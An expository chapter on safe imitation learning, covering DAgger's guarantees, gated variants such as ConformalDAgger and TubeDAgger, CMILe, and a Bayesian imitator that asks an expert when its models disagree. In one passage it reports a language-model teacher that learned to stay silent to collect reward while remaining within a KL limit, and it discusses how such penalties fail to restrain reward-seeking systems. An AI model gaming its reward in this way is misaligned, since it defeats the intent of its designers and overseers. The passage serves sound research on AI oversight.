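The no-regret inequality limits the learner's errors during training, but only on average. Suppose the learner disagrees with the operator on 1 per cent of decisions, averaged over 1,000 iterations. Every action could have been wrong in ten of those iterations if the other 990 had no errors. The theorem guarantees a good policy somewhere in the sequence, but the robot could still fall on its first trip. If there are no restarts, the fall also ends the training on which the guarantee depends.

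DAgger can let the expert operator make some of the decisions. At each step of iteration $i$, it executes the operator's action with probability $\beta_i$ and the learner's otherwise. But the guarantee holds only if the average of the $\beta_i$ falls to zero. The proof compares the states in these mixed runs with the states the learner would reach alone. The two differ only if DAgger executes the operator's action at least once, which has probability at most $T\beta_i$, where $T$ is the number of decisions in a run. This comparison is useful only once $\beta_i$ drops below $1/T$, so the proof relies on runs in which the operator makes, on average, less than one decision. With $\beta_i = 0.9^{\,i-1}$ and 10,000 decisions per shift, reaching that point takes 88 iterations.

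Ross and colleagues' experiment with the racing game Super Tux Kart shows the trade-off. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point, much like the robot on its platform. A human expert labelled the correct steering for about 1,000 images per lap, with one lap per iteration. Behaviour cloning didn't improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were all alike. With DAgger, the policy almost never fell after five iterations and never fell after 15. By then successive learners had driven 14 laps, and whenever one fell off, the game put the kart back in the middle of the track, which can't happen in the warehouse.

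Letting the expert keep some control during training can even help. In Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, learners often got stuck against obstacles and filled the data with nearly identical images. The average distance per stage was 3,030 with $\beta_i = 0.5^{\,i-1}$, slightly more than the 2,980 reached when the expert acted only in the first iteration. With $0.9^{\,i-1}$ learning was much slower, as the theory would predict, and performance was still rising when training stopped after 20 iterations.

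### Asking about fewer states

DAgger queries the expert about every state the learner visits, even those much like states the expert has already labeled. Judah, Fern and Dietterich (2012) worked out how many queries a learner can avoid by choosing which states to ask about, in *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning*.

Active learning, the branch of machine learning they drew on, can need far fewer labels in favourable cases. Suppose the robot should brake whenever a crate is closer than some unknown distance. With randomly chosen examples, locating that distance to within a fraction $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon$ labels. A learner that chooses its own examples can ask about the middle of the remaining range, halving it with every answer, and needs only about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ labels.

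But these algorithms need unlabelled states from the right distribution, and the learner can't sample the expert's states without asking the expert to act. Judah and colleagues avoided this problem by using forward training, an older algorithm by Ross and Bagnell that learns a separate policy for each time step. To train the policy for step $t$, the learner runs the policies it already has for steps 1 to $t-1$ and collects the states it reaches. Collecting these states requires no labels, so an active learner can choose a few of them to ask the expert about.

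To keep the total loss below $\varepsilon$, the worst-case analysis requires an error rate below $\varepsilon/T^2$ at each of the $T$ steps. Ignoring constants and the dependence on the confidence level, the number of labels is then

$$\underbrace{T \cdot \frac{T^2}{\varepsilon} = \frac{T^3}{\varepsilon}}_{\text{passive}} \qquad\text{against}\qquad \underbrace{T\log\frac{T^2}{\varepsilon}}_{\text{active}}.$$

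For $T = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, these come to 100 million and about 1,400. Another factor of $T$ inside the logarithm would raise the active figure only to about 1,800. The omitted constants include the complexity of the policy class and could be large, so the figures show how the two approaches scale rather than how many questions an operator would have to answer. The comparison also assumes realizability.

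Asking the operator fewer questions doesn't make training safer, because the robot still makes at least as many trips. Judah and colleagues assume a simulator in which the learner can try out its policies freely, and an active learner may draw far more unlabelled states than it asks about. On a real platform, the robot would have to drive 99 steps under partly trained policies to reach each unlabelled state at step 100.

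A learner can also waste questions if it chooses them only by its own uncertainty. Judah and colleagues give the example of a bicycle that can no longer avoid falling. The learner may be very unsure what to do, but no answer would help. Likewise, the robot needs to ask before its wheel leaves the platform.

Forward training is impractical for long horizons because it needs a policy for every step. Judah and colleagues also give an algorithm that learns one policy for all steps. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) proved bounds on both prediction error and the number of queries for general classes of policies and a noisy expert. The number of queries depends on the expert's margin, roughly how strongly she prefers her chosen action to the alternatives. According to the paper, earlier attempts to reduce DAgger's queries by active learning had no such bound.

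### Letting a gate decide who acts

Gated methods try to reduce the danger during learning by handing control to the expert. In some, the robot decides when to ask for help, and in others, the human decides when to take over. DAgger's proof doesn't automatically cover either kind, because it requires a label for every state the learner visits, and any expert control must follow a schedule that ignores the state and falls to zero over time. A useful gate depends on the state, since it gives the expert control where the learner seems likely to go wrong.

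SafeDAgger (2017) was an early version. As Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues (2025) describe it in *TubeDAgger*, the learner may act in state $s$ only if its action is close enough to the expert's:

$$\|\hat\pi(s) - \pi_E(s)\| < \tau.$$

The robot can't check this without asking the operator, so a second model, trained on earlier data, predicts whether the condition holds. If the model predicts too large a gap, the operator drives. DAgger's proof no longer applies, because the data now come from states that the robot and the operator reach together. The test also doesn't measure danger, since a five-degree steering error is harmless in the middle of the platform but could be fatal at the edge.

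EnsembleDAgger (2019) trains several policies and added a second test, which calls the expert if their proposed actions vary too much. It still calls the expert when the predicted deviation from the expert is too large. Variation is a sensible warning sign in unfamiliar states, but policies trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. The method has no proof that they won't, and its rule for calling the expert breaks DAgger's conditions in the same way as SafeDAgger's. The next section discusses a Bayesian imitator that gets a formal guarantee from disagreement between candidate models, but it needs stronger assumptions about those models.

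HG-DAgger (2019) lets the human operator decide when to take over. She can use everything she knows about the platform, including hazards the robot has no information about. But she has to watch constantly and react in time, which may be hard if the robot makes several decisions a second. DAgger's proof doesn't apply here either, since her takeovers depend on the state and there's no reason for them to become less frequent on a fixed schedule.

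LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger, both from 2021, aim to reduce the operator's workload, but neither restores DAgger's proof. LazyDAgger uses a high threshold for calling the expert and a lower one for returning control, which prevents the repeated switching that can occur near a single threshold. ThriftyDAgger works with a budget for interventions. The budget protects the operator's time, but a shift may contain more dangerous states than the budget covers.

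Part of the proof still holds when the gate rarely fires. If it fires in a fraction $p$ of runs, the other runs are the same with or without the gate, so turning it off can raise the policy's average disagreement rate by at most about $p$. To use this bound, the designers need to know how often the learner disagrees with the expert while the learner is in control. Most gated methods don't measure this because they record the expert's action only when she takes over, but the designers could estimate it by asking her to label a random sample of the other states afterwards.

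For the same reason, designers should be careful about removing a gate after training. If the operator always takes over one metre from the edge, the data contain her corrections from that point inwards but none from closer to the edge. The robot and the gate together may be quite safe, but the robot alone has the same gap in its data as a cloned policy.

How much a gate reduces risk during learning depends mostly on how often it misses a dangerous move. Suppose a half-trained robot would head for the drop 20 times in a shift, and the gate catches each attempt with probability 0.99, independently. The chance that the gate misses at least one is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18 per cent. That is much better than having no gate, when the robot is certain to fall, but still far worse than the operator's own record.

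### ConformalDAgger and what its guarantee covers

A gate trained on old data can be wrong in new conditions, and neither SafeDAgger nor EnsembleDAgger corrects it during a run. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) presents ConformalDAgger, which adjusts its measure of uncertainty each time the expert acts. It uses conformal prediction, a family of methods that put an interval around a model's prediction and tune the interval's width until it contains the true answer a chosen fraction of the time.

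In this case the prediction is the learner's action and the true answer is the expert's. Let $q_t$ set the width of the interval at step $t$, let $\alpha$ be the fraction of misses the designers accept, and let $p_t$ be the probability of seeing the expert's action. Whenever the expert's action is available, the width changes by

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \frac{\eta}{p_t}\,(\text{err}_t - \alpha),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the interval missed the expert's action and 0 if it contained it, and $\eta$ is a step size. Otherwise the width stays the same. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $\eta = 0.01$ and $p_t = 0.2$, a miss widens the interval by 0.045 and a hit narrows it by 0.005. The width settles when there are nine hits for each miss, which is the 90 per cent coverage the designers asked for. Dividing by $p_t$ makes each observation stand in for the similar steps on which the expert's action wasn't available.

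The robot hands control to the operator when the interval gets too wide. The operator can also take control at any time, so the method is both robot-gated and human-gated. After each batch of runs, the learner retrains on the enlarged data set.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the long-run miss rate approaches $\alpha$ for any sequence of states and expert actions. With a constant step size and a constant $p$, their bound becomes

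$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{B + \eta/p}{\eta\,T},$$

where $B$ is the largest possible prediction error. It makes most sense as an average over which labels happen to arrive, because a run with no labels never adjusts its interval at all. For $B = 1$, $\eta = 0.1$ and $p = 0.2$, the right-hand side is $15/T$. Over 10,000 steps this is 0.0015, which is negligible. Over 100 steps it is 0.15, so a target of 10 per cent allows a miss rate of up to 25 per cent. The algorithm resets its intervals at the start of every episode, so the shorter horizon is often the relevant one. Zhao and colleagues themselves caution that robots usually run for a finite time.

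The guarantee limits how often the interval misses the expert's action, but not how often the robot does harm. On a shift of 10,000 decisions, 90 per cent coverage permits 1,000 misses, and all of them could be near the edge. Even when the interval contains the expert's action, the robot may act unsafely, because it carries out its own prediction, which may differ from the expert's action by nearly the width of the interval.

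The interval can also widen too late, because its width depends on past errors and not on the current state. If the robot has driven well all morning, its interval is still narrow when it approaches the drop for the first time, and widens only after the operator's actions show that the predictions were wrong. This delay is reasonable when errors build up gradually and no single one matters much, but it makes the interval a poor warning of a first fatal mistake.

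The experiments mainly test a different problem, an expert who changes her mind. In simulation, a robot learned from ten demonstrations to carry a cup to a goal, and the expert switched to a new goal at the sixth of 15 deployment episodes (numbered from zero). In that episode, the expert's share of control rose from about 20 per cent to about 60 per cent with ConformalDAgger, but stayed near 30 per cent with EnsembleDAgger. ConformalDAgger's miss rate peaked at 0.4 and settled at 0.2, while the baseline's peaked at 1.0 and settled at 0.4. ConformalDAgger's retrained policies also matched the new goal sooner, and it needed fewer interventions than LazyDAgger. If the target miss rate was 10 per cent, as in the paper's other experiments, the interval still missed about twice as often as intended.

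When the expert stayed the same, all the methods did about equally well. In another test, the robot started from an unfamiliar position, which is closer to the covariate shift that endangers the warehouse robot. ConformalDAgger and EnsembleDAgger performed similarly in that test, and only marginally better than the other two methods.

Zhao and colleagues also tested ConformalDAgger on a real robot arm that wiped a line off a whiteboard with a sponge. They trained its first policy on 50 demonstrations of a straight wipe, and then the expert switched to a zigzag. After the switch, ConformalDAgger requested up to about 35 time steps of help in total. SafeDAgger and EnsembleDAgger increased their requests only slightly, and their retrained policies produced a less distinct zigzag. This is good evidence that ConformalDAgger detects changes in the expert's behaviour. The experiments didn't measure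 accidents, and wiping a whiteboard is unlikely to cause them.

### TubeDAgger

TubeDAgger's gate checks where the robot is instead of comparing its action with the expert's. The learner may steer differently from the expert as long as the robot stays within the range of positions it would normally occupy at that moment under the expert's control.

Lemmel and colleagues first collect runs of the expert and use them to compute a reach-tube, a sequence of regions, one for each time step, that should contain the states the expert reaches. Each region is an ellipsoid with centre $c_t$, radius $r_t$ and a matrix $A_t$ that sets its shape. The gate measures how far the current state is from the centre, relative to the radius:

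$$d_t = \frac{\|A_t(s_t - c_t)\|}{r_t}.$$

The expert takes over when $d_t$ exceeds an upper threshold $\beta_+$ and returns control to the learner when it falls below a lower threshold $\beta_-$. For example, when the tube's radius is one metre and the thresholds are 0.8 and 0.5, the expert takes over if the robot is more than 80 centimetres from the centre and returns control once it is within 50 centimetres. The learner adds the expert's actions to its data and retrains after each run.

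The gate doesn't have to learn anything during training. This is an advantage over SafeDAgger, whose gate is least reliable at the start, when the policy is also least reliable. Designers can also check in advance whether the tube overlaps any known hazard.

The protection has limits. Lemmel and colleagues computed their tubes at a nominal confidence of 80 per cent, which is low for a safety boundary. The robot in the example has a margin of 20 centimetres, so it can leave the tube between checks if it moves at one metre a second and the gate checks once a second. The algorithm also adds random noise to the expert's actions to diversify the data, so when the robot has strayed towards the edge, the noise perturbs the actions meant to bring it back.

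The gate must also compare the robot's position with the right part of the tube. If a delivery holds the robot up for 30 seconds, the gate may use the region the robot would have reached without the delay. Lemmel and colleagues list the need for this time alignment as a limitation. They also warn that if the tube is too narrow, the expert does nearly everything and the method becomes behaviour cloning, while too wide a tube ends training early with a mediocre policy.

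The TubeDAgger experiments compared the method with LazyDAgger and EnsembleDAgger on simulated control tasks, with experts trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives the median reward of the trained policy over five runs, using the best thresholds found for each method, and the average number of times control switched between the learner and the expert before the learner solved the task. Each cell lists the results for LazyDAgger, EnsembleDAgger and TubeDAgger, in that order.

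| Task | Reward | Changes of control |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged "ant" | 8,013 / 8,066 / 7,740 | 242 / 220 / 187 |
| Two-legged "half-cheetah" | 10,197 / 10,790 / 9,135 | 536 / 109 / 84 |
| Double pendulum | 8,651 / 8,666 / 9,360 | 2,327 / 0 / 0 |
| Single pendulum | 1,000 / 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,426 / 284 / 32 |

TubeDAgger has the fewest changes of control, or ties for the fewest, on every task. The paper describes its rewards as equal to the others', but this seems inaccurate for the half-cheetah, where they are 10 per cent below LazyDAgger's and 15 per cent below EnsembleDAgger's. The counts are also uncertain. An appendix reports 10 changes for TubeDAgger on the ant instead of 187, and 188 for EnsembleDAgger on the double pendulum instead of none. TubeDAgger still has the fewest changes on all four tasks in the appendix, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the difference.

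The paper also presents TubeDAgger as less sensitive than LazyDAgger to the choice of thresholds. On the double pendulum, LazyDAgger's reward ranged from about 8,950 to 270 depending on the thresholds. TubeDAgger scored about 9,080 with three of its four settings and 5,577 with the fourth, which let the learner keep control up to the tube's boundary. On the half-cheetah, TubeDAgger's results ranged from 7,338 to below zero. The tests also covered a much wider range of thresholds for LazyDAgger, so they don't show which method is easier to tune.

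The number of changes of control is a poor measure of safety, because one takeover can last a second or an hour, and a robot that falls without handing control to the expert adds nothing to the count. In a small navigation example, the reward earned by the learner and expert together stayed steady throughout training, which suggests that the gate prevented crashes there. The paper does not report how many failures occurred during training on the larger tasks.

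TubeDAgger includes a formal safety check that applies after training. It computes a second tube for the finished policy. If every region of this tube lies inside the matching region of the expert's tube, and the finished policy stays in its own tube with probability $p$, then it stays in the expert's tube with probability at least $p$. This could be a useful test before the operator stops supervising, but it does not cover the training runs. The paper also gives no proof that DAgger's performance bound holds if the tube determines when the expert takes control.

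### Keeping every intermediate policy close to the expert

A proof about risk during learning has to cover the policies used during training. *On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning* (Tu, Robey and colleagues, 2021) gives such a proof for systems that naturally settle down after a disturbance. Its algorithm, CMILe, blends the expert's and learner's actions instead of using a gate. It starts with the expert in full control and gradually shifts towards the learner.

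Let $\pi_0$ be the expert. In each round the current policy $\pi_k$ drives, the learner fits a new policy $\hat\pi_k$ to the expert's actions in the states it reaches, and the next driver is

$$\pi_{k+1} = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_k + \alpha\,\hat\pi_k.$$

If the action is a steering angle, $\alpha = 0.15$ means the second driver combines 85 per cent of the operator's angle with 15 per cent of the learner's. If the learner's angle is 20 degrees too large, the wheel turns only 3 degrees too far. The expert's share after $k$ rounds is $(1-\alpha)^k$, which is about 20 per cent after ten rounds and 2 per cent after 24. A final step removes the remainder. Until then, the operator has to supply an action at every step of training, which takes a lot of her time.

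CMILe also restricts each update in two ways. The new policy has to stay close to the previous one on the latest data, and every blended policy has to keep the system stable in a sense that Tu and colleagues call incremental gain stability. In its simplest form, this means that if two runs start at slightly different states and one of them receives disturbances $w_t$, the distances $\Delta_t$ between them satisfy

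$$\sum_t \|\Delta_t\| \le \zeta\,\|\Delta_0\| + \gamma\sum_t \|w_t\|$$

for some constants $\zeta$ and $\gamma$. The learner's deviation from the expert is itself a kind of disturbance, so small errors in its actions cause only small deviations in its path. They cannot compound as they do in behaviour cloning's worst case.

With high probability, the resulting theorem bounds the imitation loss of all the intermediate policies at once. The imitation loss is the total distance between the policy's actions and the expert's along the policy's own run. In the simplest case, with the same closeness limit $c$ in every round, the bound for the $k$-th policy is

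$$\alpha k\,\big[\,2\Gamma + 8L\gamma\,(c + \Gamma)\,\big],$$

where $L$ limits how quickly the difference between two policies can change from one state to the next, and $\Gamma$ is a statistical error that shrinks as the number of runs per round grows. For $\alpha = 0.1$, $L = \gamma = 1$ and $c = \Gamma$, it is $1.8k\Gamma$, so the allowed error is ten times larger for the tenth policy than for the first. Halving $\Gamma$ takes about four times as many runs per round. DAgger's theorem has no comparable statement about a particular policy in the middle of training.

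A bound on the imitation loss can also limit the chance of an accident. In the stable case, the expected total distance between the learner's path and the expert's is at most a constant times the expected loss. Suppose this expected distance is one centimetre per run, and the operator never comes within a metre of the edge, so the robot must stray at least a metre to fall. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its average. Here it shows that the chance of a fall is at most 1 per cent in each run. Adding this up over 250 training runs gives a useless bound of 250 per cent. For this bound to keep the risk over the whole of training below 1 per cent, the expected distance would have to be less than 0.04 millimetres per run.

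CMILe's assumptions exclude much of the original problem. It needs a known model of the system, a stable expert whose policy is among the candidates, and fresh starting states for every run. The robot on the platform is stable only under disturbances too small to push it over the edge, because it does not return to its path after a fall. Tu and colleagues show why the stability requirement matters by constructing a simple unstable system that the expert controls perfectly. With a probability of at least about 18 per cent, the expert's demonstrations omit one direction of motion. A cloned policy can then fit the demonstrations exactly and still have an expected imitation loss of at least $4(2^T - 1)/m$, where $m$ is the number of demonstrations. For $T = 20$ and $m = 1{,}000$, this is about 4,200.

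For strongly stable systems, the number of runs needed for a given imitation loss doesn't grow with the horizon. The number grows as stability weakens, and the bound for CMILe is then worse than Tu and colleagues' bound for behaviour cloning with a stability constraint. In their experiments, however, CMILe often did better. In tests using 250 runs of 100 steps on a system with adjustable stability, the median final distance from the expert's path at the least stable setting was 2.07 for behaviour cloning, 1.54 for CMILe and 0.95 for DAgger. At the most stable setting, the distances were 0.34, 0.20 and 0.32. Adding a penalty that encouraged stability improved nearly all of these results, most clearly for behaviour cloning at the most stable setting, where the distance fell to 0.15.

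Tu and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk sideways while random forces pushed it. A version of CMILe that kept the data from earlier rounds produced finished policies that didn't fall at 0.2 or 0.3 metres per second, but these results don't measure risk during learning. The walking experiments left out the explicit stability constraint, which Tu and colleagues call challenging to enforce, because it seemed unnecessary in practice. In a separate test on a linear system, the constraint had made only a small difference, and only when the expert was nearly unstable and data were scarce. The version that ran on the walking robot therefore doesn't satisfy all the conditions of the theorem that limits risk during learning.

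## A Bayesian imitator that acts only when its models agree

CMILe's theorem covers the policies used during training, but it requires restarts and a system that settles down after a disturbance. The learner that Cohen and colleagues published in 2022 needs neither. It starts with only a list of policies the expert might be following, and it learns during a single run. With high probability, it never takes an action by itself that the expert would never take. This holds in any environment, even one that changes over time or responds to events from long ago.

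However, the list has to include the expert's true policy, and the expert has to stay available indefinitely because training never formally ends. Most of the bounds are also far too loose to be numerically useful, although the algorithm did well in a small simulation.

### The algorithm

The learner is Bayesian, which means that it gives every candidate a weight for how plausible it is and revises the weights as evidence arrives. The candidates are models of the expert. After the history $h_t$, which is everything that has happened before step $t$, a model $\pi$ gives each action $a$ a probability $\pi(a \mid h_t)$. The designers choose a set $\Pi$ of models and give each one a prior weight $w(\pi)$ above zero, so that the weights add up to 1. The set can be infinite if its members can be listed one by one. At every step, the learner does the following:

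1. It computes each model's current weight (the posterior) by multiplying the prior weight by the probabilities the model gave to the expert's past actions, and then rescaling so that the weights add up to 1:
$$w(\pi \mid h_t) \;\propto\; w(\pi)\prod_{k<t,\ \text{queried}} \pi(a_k \mid h_k).$$
Only queried steps count, because the learner's own actions are no evidence about the expert.
2. It ranks the models by weight and forms a top set. The $n$-th model $\pi_n$ belongs to this set if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of all models down to and including itself:
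$$w(\pi_n \mid h_t) \;\ge\; \alpha \sum_{m \le n} w(\pi_m \mid h_t).$$
A smaller $\alpha$ keeps more models.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives to it:
$$\hat\pi(a \mid h_t) = \min_{\pi \,\in\, \text{top set}} \pi(a \mid h_t).$$
4. It takes each action with this lowest probability. If the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the learner uses the remainder, $\theta_t = 1 - \sum_a \hat\pi(a \mid h_t)$, as its probability of querying. The expert then chooses the action, and the environment responds to her choice.

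Suppose the warehouse robot reaches a pillar that the operator sometimes passes on the left and sometimes on the right. The learner has three models of her, and $\alpha = 0.1$.

| Model | Prior weight | Probability of left | Probability of right | Weight after she passes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.692 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.277 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.031 |

At first all three models are in the top set, since even C, the least plausible, has a weight of 0.2, above the required 0.1. The lowest probability that any of them gives is 0.1 for left (from C) and 0.1 for right (from A). The robot therefore passes left by itself with probability 0.1, right by itself with probability 0.1, and asks the operator with probability 0.8.

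Suppose it asks and she passes on the left. Multiplying each prior weight by the model's probability of left gives 0.45, 0.18 and 0.02, and dividing by their sum, 0.65, gives the last column. C's weight is now below 0.1, so it drops out of the top set, though it can return if her later choices favour it. If the models give the same probabilities at the next pillar, the lowest in the top set are 0.6 for left and 0.1 for right, so the chance of a query falls to 0.3.

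If B is the true model, the robot's own probabilities, 0.6 and 0.1, don't exceed the operator's 0.6 and 0.4. Her answers to queries add to both, which brings the total probability of left to $0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.78$. This is 1.3 times her own 0.6, and the factor can't exceed $1 + \theta_t = 1.3$ for either action. The theorems about bad events depend on this bound.

If C is the true model, the learner has excluded it too early, and the robot now passes left far more often than the operator would. With $\alpha = 0.02$, C would have stayed in the top set and the chance of a query would still be 0.8. A smaller $\alpha$ therefore lowers the risk of excluding the true model but takes more of the operator's time.

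### Why queries become rare

Let $|A|$ be the number of available actions and $w(\pi_E)$ the prior weight of the expert's true policy. The first theorem bounds the cubes of the query probabilities over an endless run:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\Big] \;\le\; K, \qquad K = \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w(\pi_E)} + 12\right).$$

An infinite sum of nonnegative terms is finite only if the terms shrink towards zero, so the learner can't keep asking at a steady rate, though it may still ask infinitely often. For example, if $\theta_t$ were $1/\sqrt{t}$, the cubes would sum to about 2.6, but the learner would ask around 200 times in the first 10,000 steps and 2,000 times in the first million. The next section covers how many queries such a learner needs.

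The cubes appear because the imitator sees the expert's choice only when it asks. Cohen and colleagues first analysed an observer who sees every choice, and proved that the squares of the disagreement $\theta_t$ have a bounded sum. Large disagreements can't last in that case, because each choice tends to reduce the weight of the models that predicted it badly. The imitator gets this evidence only with probability $\theta_t$, so each step contributes $\theta_t \times \theta_t^2$ to the sum. At a disagreement of 0.1, each step adds 0.001 instead of 0.01, so the disagreement can last ten times as long.

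The size of $K$ comes from an indirect proof. A weighted average of the top $n$ models has a total squared error of at most $6/w(\pi_E) + 3$, whatever $n$ is. But the learner uses the models individually, so the proof must recover the $n$-th model from the average of the top $n$ and the average of the top $n-1$. This can multiply the errors by $1/\alpha$, and their squares by $1/\alpha^2$. Since the top set can have up to about $1/\alpha$ members, summing their errors contributes another factor of $1/\alpha$. Cohen and colleagues did not find a more direct proof, and don't know whether the dependence on $\alpha^3$ can be improved.

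### Why the truth rarely drops out

Everything the algorithm promises about safety depends on the true policy remaining in the top set. The second theorem covers the entire run:

$$P(\pi_E \text{ is in the top set at every step}) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{\alpha}{w(\pi_E)}.$$

The proof uses the reciprocal of the true policy's weight. In the pillar example, if B is true, the reciprocal starts at $1/0.3 = 3.33$. If the operator passes left, B's weight falls to 0.277 and the reciprocal rises to 3.61. If she passes right, the weight rises to 0.343 and the reciprocal falls to 2.92. She passes left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4, so the expected reciprocal is still $0.6 \times 3.61 + 0.4 \times 2.92 = 3.33$. In general, the reciprocal is a supermartingale, meaning that its expected value never increases, because the actions used to update the weights come from the true policy.

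*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains the next step by comparing the reciprocal to a share price. Nobody can expect to profit from holding a share whose expected price never rises. If the price had more than a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching a hundred times its starting value, an investor could make money on average by buying a share and selling it at that point. So the chance can be at most 1 per cent.

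A model with a weight above $\alpha$ is always in the top set, since the weights it is compared with add up to at most 1. The true policy can drop out only if its weight falls from $w(\pi_E)$ to $\alpha$, which multiplies the reciprocal of the weight by $w(\pi_E)/\alpha$. The chance that this ever happens is at most $\alpha/w(\pi_E)$. With a prior weight of one in a thousand and an $\alpha$ of one in a hundred thousand, this chance is at most 1 per cent, however long the robot runs. CMILe's accident bound, by contrast, adds up the risk over every training run.

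### How close the learner stays to the expert

Call it $G$ if the true policy stays in the top set throughout. Under $G$, the learner's own probability for each action is never above the expert's, as in the pillar example, and the shortfalls add up to exactly $\theta_t$. The third theorem combines this with the bound on querying:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\Big(\sum_{a}\big|\hat\pi(a \mid h_t) - \pi_E(a \mid h_t)\big|\Big)^3 \,\Big|\, G\Big] \;\le\; \frac{K}{1 - \alpha/w(\pi_E)}.$$

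The learner's policy therefore converges to the expert's. That alone would not make a run safe, because small errors early on can send events down a different path. The fourth theorem compares whole histories, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

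Let $P_L$ be the distribution of histories over $t$ steps with the learner in place, and $P_E$ the distribution with the expert in control throughout. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P_L(\cdot \mid G)\,\big\|\,P_E(\cdot \mid G)\big) \;\le\; \frac{K^{1/3}\,t^{2/3}}{\big(1-\alpha/w(\pi_E)\big)^2} - \log\left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{w(\pi_E)}\right).$$

The power $t^{2/3}$ follows from the first theorem. If the cubes of the query probabilities add up to at most $K$, the probabilities themselves add up to at most $K^{1/3}t^{2/3}$ over $t$ steps. The divergence per step goes to zero, as with sublinear regret, but the total may keep growing.

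KL divergence isn't symmetrical. The theorem puts the learner's distribution first, which penalises the learner much more for adding behaviour of its own than for leaving out some of the expert's. Suppose the operator would steer towards the edge with probability one in a billion, and the learner does so with probability 0.1. The divergence for this one decision is about 1.75, and it would be infinite if the operator's probability were exactly zero. If the two probabilities are swapped, so that the learner almost never does something the operator does a tenth of the time, the divergence is only about 0.11.

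An ordinary Bayesian imitator, which averages its models and never asks the expert, has only the opposite guarantee. In an unfamiliar situation, it must give some probability to actions the expert would never take, because its data don't rule them out. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues studied what happens when designers use such an imitator to restrain a reinforcement learner in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024). Developers of language models do something similar when they train a model to earn reward but penalise it for departing from a "base policy" that imitates human text. If the base policy gives a terrible action a probability of 0.001, a system that matches the base policy exactly incurs no penalty, even if no person would take that action. A system that seeks reward may also find such actions and take them often.

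Their experiment illustrates the problem with six trained policies on one task. A language model played a teacher in a simulated conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Its KL divergence from the base policy was limited to 10 or 20 over a whole conversation. With the limit of 20, it learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of conversations, it preferred the base model's teaching to this policy's about 89 per cent of the time. The paper argues that human teachers would behave like this in fewer than one conversation in 22,000, so even the limit of 10 failed to keep the system that close to people.

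The imitator that takes the lowest probability would avoid this in theory. Under $G$, its probabilities are never above the expert's. The divergence divides by these probabilities, so a policy's divergence from the imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the expert, and a limit on the first also limits the second. The 2024 paper doesn't test this, because no one has found a practical way to approximate the imitator for a language model.

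### Keeping unlikely events unlikely

The fifth theorem bounds the probability of a bad event with the learner in place, given its probability under the expert. The learner may be more likely than the expert to take a given action, but under $G$ by at most a factor of $1 + \theta_t$. Multiplying these factors over a run gives

$$\frac{P_L(\text{history})}{P_E(\text{history})} \;\le\; \prod_{k=0}^{t-1}(1+\theta_k)$$

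for any history in which the true policy has stayed in the top set. If the learner asked with probability 0.1 at each of ten steps and then never again, no such history could be more than $1.1^{10} \approx 2.6$ times as likely as under the expert.

Unfortunately, the first theorem limits the queries only on average. A bad event might consist mainly of strange runs in which the learner's models disagree for much longer than usual, and the product could be enormous in exactly those runs. The proof has to allow for this, and the result is much weaker. If $p$ is the probability of the bad event $B$ under the expert, then over $t$ steps

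$$P_L(B \text{ and } G) \;\le\; \frac{t^2 K}{\left(\log\dfrac{t^2K}{27p} - 3\log\log\left(1 + \dfrac{t^{2/3}K^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^{3}}.$$

Bounding the probability of $B$ itself requires adding the probability that $G$ fails, which is at most $\alpha/w(\pi_E)$. The right-hand side goes to zero as $p$ does, but very slowly, roughly as $1/(\log(1/p))^3$, so making an event a thousand times less likely under the expert usually changes the bound little.

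The theorem needs no limit on how bad the event is, and the designers don't have to tell the learner which events to avoid.

### The travel agency

Cohen and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated travel agency. A consultant has three clients who sometimes want a restaurant recommendation. For each request, she makes four yes-or-no choices about the restaurant, such as whether it should have a Michelin star or plenty of vegetarian dishes. She chooses by intuition and varies her choices because the clients like variety. For each client and feature, she chooses "yes" with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Three clients and four features give $3^{12} = 531{,}441$ possible models of the consultant.

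A client quits if some other set of probabilities explains the recommendations more than a hundred times better than the right probabilities do. If a client always wants a Michelin star, a single restaurant without one makes them quit.

The learner used $\alpha = 10^{-14}$ and ran for $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ steps. Requests arrive in three-eighths of the steps on average, or about 12,300 times. In the other steps there is nothing to decide, and all the models agree. Over 20 runs with different random seeds, the learner queried the consultant 486.75 ± 52.63 times per run, so she handled about 4 per cent of the requests. No client quit in any run.

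With such a small $\alpha$, even very implausible models can affect the learner's behaviour. In one run, after 1,000 steps, the learner considered a combination of features for the second client. The leading model assigned it a probability of 0.22, but another model, about four million times less plausible, assigned it 0.11. That model was still in the top set, so the learner used 0.11 and left the rest of the probability for queries.

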